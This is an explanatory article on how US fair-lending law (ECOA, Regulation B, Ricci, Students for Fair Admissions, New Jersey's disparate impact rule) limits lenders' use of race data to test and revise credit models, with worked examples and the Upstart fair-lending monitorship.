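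## May a lender use race data to change its model?

A lender may use race data to measure its model's results, and it can probably use those measurements to choose between models that do not use race as an input. Adding a fairness goal to the training process is legally riskier, and setting a different cut-off for each race almost certainly violates ECOA. No court seems to have ruled on whether a credit lender may choose between models this way or train one with a fairness goal. These legal limits matter because an audit does little for applicants if the lender cannot lawfully act on the result.

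### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The inputs to a credit model overlap, so two different sets of inputs can predict default about equally well and still approve different people. A search for a less discriminatory alternative makes use of this:

1. Measure the current model's accuracy and adverse impact ratio. Outside mortgages, this normally means estimating race.
2. Train many other models by leaving out combinations of inputs or changing the settings that control training.
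3. Test each model on borrowers left out of its training.
4. Reject any model that is much less accurate or creates a new disparity for another group, such as women.
5. Choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity, and test it again on fresh data. Among hundreds of models, some will look fairer only by chance.

In the invented example below, a lender has 200 Black and 800 white applicants and enough money for 660 loans. Accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

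| | Accuracy | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (current) | 0.760 | 100 (50%) | 560 (70%) | 0.71 | 40 |
| Model B | 0.758 | 116 (58%) | 544 (68%) | 0.85 | 41 |
| Model C | 0.735 | 130 (65%) | 530 (66%) | 0.98 | 52 |

Suppose model A's accuracy varies by about 0.005 from one test sample to the next. Model B is only 0.002 less accurate than model A, so the two predict about equally well. Model C is 0.025 less accurate than model A and would lead to 12 more defaults. The lender would choose model B.

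Model B does not use race, but the lender preferred it because of its effect on Black applicants. Opponents of such searches regard that preference as discrimination.

### Four uses of race data

| Use | Does race help shape the model? | Does race affect how the lender scores an individual? | Legal risk under ECOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a finished model | No | No | Low |
| Choosing between models | Only in the final choice | No | Unsettled, probably acceptable |
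| Adding a fairness term in training | Yes | No | Unsettled, higher |
| Different cut-offs by group | Not necessarily | Yes | Very high |

**Measuring a finished model.** Testing a model for bias after it is built doesn't change any loan decision, and Regulation B provides for self-tests and for monitoring mortgage applications by race. Collecting the mortgage data would be pointless if § 1002.6 banned measurement, though an opponent could still cite that section.

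The argument for using race data to choose between models is that the chosen model gives two people with the same file the same answer, whatever their race. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax describes the method as using awareness of a model's effects on protected groups to find neutral alternatives.

The argument against using race data to change a model is that the lender would be changing its standards because of race. Regulation B's definition of a credit transaction includes "standards of creditworthiness", so a white applicant whom model A would have approved but model B rejects could make this argument.

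Both sides can draw on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, saw that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that the city could have discarded the results only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair chance.

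A lender that searches for alternatives before launching a model resembles an employer designing a test, because no applicant has a result to lose. Replacing a model already in use is closer to what New Haven did, although the new model applies to future applicants, who have not spent months studying for an exam. The lender would take a much greater risk if it ran a model on pending applications, looked at the racial mix of the approvals and then switched models.

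The April 2026 rule makes *Ricci* less useful to lenders as a defence. If ECOA does not recognise disparate impact, a credit card company cannot easily show that it had to change its model to avoid liability under that law, though a mortgage lender can still point to the Fair Housing Act.

Opponents draw a broader principle from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down university admissions programmes that gave weight to applicants' race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the Court's warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". On that view, choosing inputs because they raise one group's approval rate is an indirect racial preference.

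The decision interpreted the Constitution and the law on recipients of federal money, not ECOA. It also concerned universities that used the race of individual applicants, which model B does not use. Fagan writes that universities may still recruit based on race-neutral factors such as socioeconomic status, even though they correlate with race.

A lender can probably choose model B, particularly before launch and when the loss of accuracy is too small to matter. Its case would be stronger if it could also show that the inputs it dropped added almost nothing to the predictions. Having such a reason matters more under the 2026 commentary, which treats a stand-in for race as unlawful if someone designed it to advantage a group, not only to disadvantage one.

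Fagan proposes a test that depends less on which group gains. He imagines a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once the bank adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power, so they were only stand-ins for divorce. Fagan would require lenders to remove such proxies when a model predicts equally well without them. Where removing them would make the model slightly less accurate, he suggests that lawmakers could cap their use.

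A lender that asked applicants their race for a self-test may use their answers only for that test. Using the test's results to pick a replacement model seems defensible as corrective action, but training the replacement on the answers would be much harder to defend.

**Adding a fairness term in training.** Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can instead tell the algorithm to minimise:

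prediction error + λ × gap in average scores between groups

Here λ is the weight on the gap. Suppose one version of a model has an error of 0.200 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.04. If λ is zero, the algorithm picks the first. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.210 and 0.207, so it picks the second. The algorithm needs each past borrower's race, or an estimate of it, but the finished model does not use race as an input.

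Supporters of this use can argue that the finished model still scores everyone by the same formula. Fagan cites legal scholars on both sides. Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Ho and Xiang argue that these methods necessarily take race into account, and Bent thinks they need the same justification as affirmative action.

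Training 10,000 models and keeping the one with the smallest gap is much the same as adding a fairness term. But the fairness term is riskier, because it uses race to help set the model's weights and puts an explicit racial target in the code.

A lender might set different cut-offs by race, approving white applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 10% and Black applicants with a risk of up to 12%. A Black applicant and a white applicant who both have a predicted risk of 11% would then get different decisions because of their race, which is clear disparate treatment. The lender would also have to know or estimate each applicant's race before deciding.

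The best argument for separate cut-offs is accuracy. If Black applicants with a predicted risk of 12% default 10% of the time, the two cut-offs represent the same real risk. But ECOA has no exception for this. It does let lenders consider an older applicant's age in that person's favour, so Congress knew how to write such an exception. In employment, Congress expressly banned different cut-off scores by race in 1991. Lenders used to have a limited way to favour a racial group through special purpose credit programs, but the April 2026 rule ended that.

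### The monitorship of Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that assesses consumer loan applicants for banks and investors. Its model uses education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax would test its model as an independent monitor. BLDS, one of the companies now suing the CFPB over the April rule, was part of the monitor's team.

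The monitor estimated race using BISG with weights. It gave every applicant the same loan amount and term so differences in what people requested would not affect the results. An adverse impact ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. Relman Colfax considered this stricter threshold sensible because developers can adjust and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

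Black applicants were the only group with a ratio below 0.90 in data from early 2021 and early 2022. The public reports do not give the exact figure. Racial gaps in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold for concern. No single input appeared to act as a close proxy for race, although the method could not rule out that a combination of inputs did. The company called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

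The search produced many alternatives, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | 0.90 or more |
| Accepted loan offers | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
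| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the current model's average prediction error. It treated an alternative as accurate enough if its average error was within 10 points of the current model's, since Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it launched the model. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended the method for future updates instead of asking Upstart to adopt Model 2.

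The profit estimates are weak evidence against the alternatives because they assume that the current model is right about every borrower. But all three models overestimated defaults on a set of older loans, and Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying who would default. Upstart's error measure also covers early repayment, which reduces the interest that investors earn.

In a separate test, the monitor compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a less discriminatory alternative. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in accuracy may not last. But the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove, so the test was not clean.

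### When is an alternative good enough?

Upstart rejected the 10-point range, preferring to test both models on the same borrowers and measure the difference directly. An unusually difficult sample affects both models, so this method can detect a small but consistent difference even when each model's error varies a lot between samples. Upstart also argued that it depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

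Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) replies that a real difference in accuracy can still be too small to matter. Developers optimize the current model for a chosen measure, so alternatives usually do slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and testing could become "window-dressing". Some other lenders accept a drop of up to 5% in a standard measure of accuracy.

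Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is more accurate, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender can reasonably give up. The monitor's range is a poor way to set that limit too, because it shrinks as the lender runs more tests. With the number of tests Upstart normally ran, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. A limit based on expected losses would be more stable, if the lender could estimate them without assuming that its current model is right.

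The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart now searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. When the ratio is below 0.80, it plans to use adversarial debiasing, a training method in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps reduce them. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), an Upstart executive said that the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. The monitor had not verified Upstart's claims about its approach.

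Two of Upstart's ideas took race into account more directly than Model 2 did. Before the monitorship, Upstart began adjusting the income figures it used for graduates of colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group, so that these colleges matched others on average. It later proposed a special purpose credit program that would use census tracts to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it. Both ideas would be harder to defend under the 2026 rule than a choice between two neutral models.

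### The CFPB's position in January 2025

Less than a year after the monitorship ended, federal examiners were telling lenders to run similar searches. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Examiners used free, publicly available debiasing software to build alternatives that kept each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully and predict about as well as the originals.

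The examiners did not order the card lenders to adopt those models, but told them to search for alternatives, document the business need for each model and explain their choices. The CFPB published no accuracy figures or impact ratios and did not name the lenders, so outsiders cannot check what it counted as comparable.

Some car lenders used more than a thousand inputs in their models. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without assessing how much it helped, even when they had found that it was among the best predictors of a protected attribute. Examiners told them to review inputs before using them and to consider alternatives.

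The CFPB's 2026 rule replaced this position. Under the agency's current reading of ECOA, a lender does not have to adopt a less discriminatory model, and a lender that adopts one voluntarily has to be more careful about its reasons.

### The mortgage bankers' case against New Jersey

States can still require what the CFPB no longer requires. New Jersey does so through its disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued state officials over the rule in federal court on September 3, 2026. The association's lawyers call New Jersey's approach "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation", according to Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. Romero reported the next day that no judge had ruled.

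The association argues that a lender can reliably avoid liability only by balancing its results by race. According to the suit, the rule requires a mortgage lender to prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. *Lawsuit challenges New Jersey's disparate impact rule*, from Pacific Legal Foundation, the law firm that represents the association, calls this proving a negative. The search described above supports this objection. A lender can always train another model, so it can never show that it has tried them all. Its safest course is to keep adjusting the model until the racial gap disappears, making each adjustment with race in mind.

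The suit claims that other parts of the rule add to the pressure. A challenger can rely on state or national figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. The rule also lets a lender cite an interest in achieving diversity to justify a challenged practice. A lender that favours an underrepresented group might therefore have a defence under state law for something that federal law forbids. Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) calls this a "double-bind".

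The association adds that in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims only within limits meant to prevent this outcome. A plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused the gap, the business must have a fair chance to defend the policy, and any remedy must be race-neutral. The association claims that New Jersey discarded these protections, and that the rule violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and conflicts with federal law. It asks the court to strike down the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending.

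A lender can reduce a disparity without favouring anyone by race. If it drops an input that adds nothing to its predictions, every applicant faces the same new standard. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court accepted that "mere awareness of race" does not make a neutral policy unlawful. ECOA leaves state credit discrimination laws in force unless they are inconsistent with it. When New Jersey adopted its disparate impact rule, the state maintained that the rule did not "create additional liability" under its existing law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025).

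Federal courts have rejected similar objections to HUD's disparate impact rule for housing. In 2023 Judge Richard Leon in Washington, D.C., ruled against an insurers' association, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023). He held that the rule stayed within the Supreme Court's limits, according to Mondaq's *US District Court Grants HUD's Summary Judgment Motion in Disparate Impact Case*. In another insurers' challenge, Judge Pallmeyer accepted that such rules may impose costs but wrote that achieving fair housing "can be costly for any sector", Courthouse News reports.

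These rulings help New Jersey only in part, because HUD's rule makes the plaintiff prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The suit looks stronger against the shifted burden of proof and the use of general population figures than against disparate impact liability as a whole. A judge could strike down those two features and leave the rest of New Jersey's rule in place. Fagan would also leave the burden with plaintiffs, but only if they can get the data they need to test the lender's model, because a lender has little incentive to search hard for evidence against itself.
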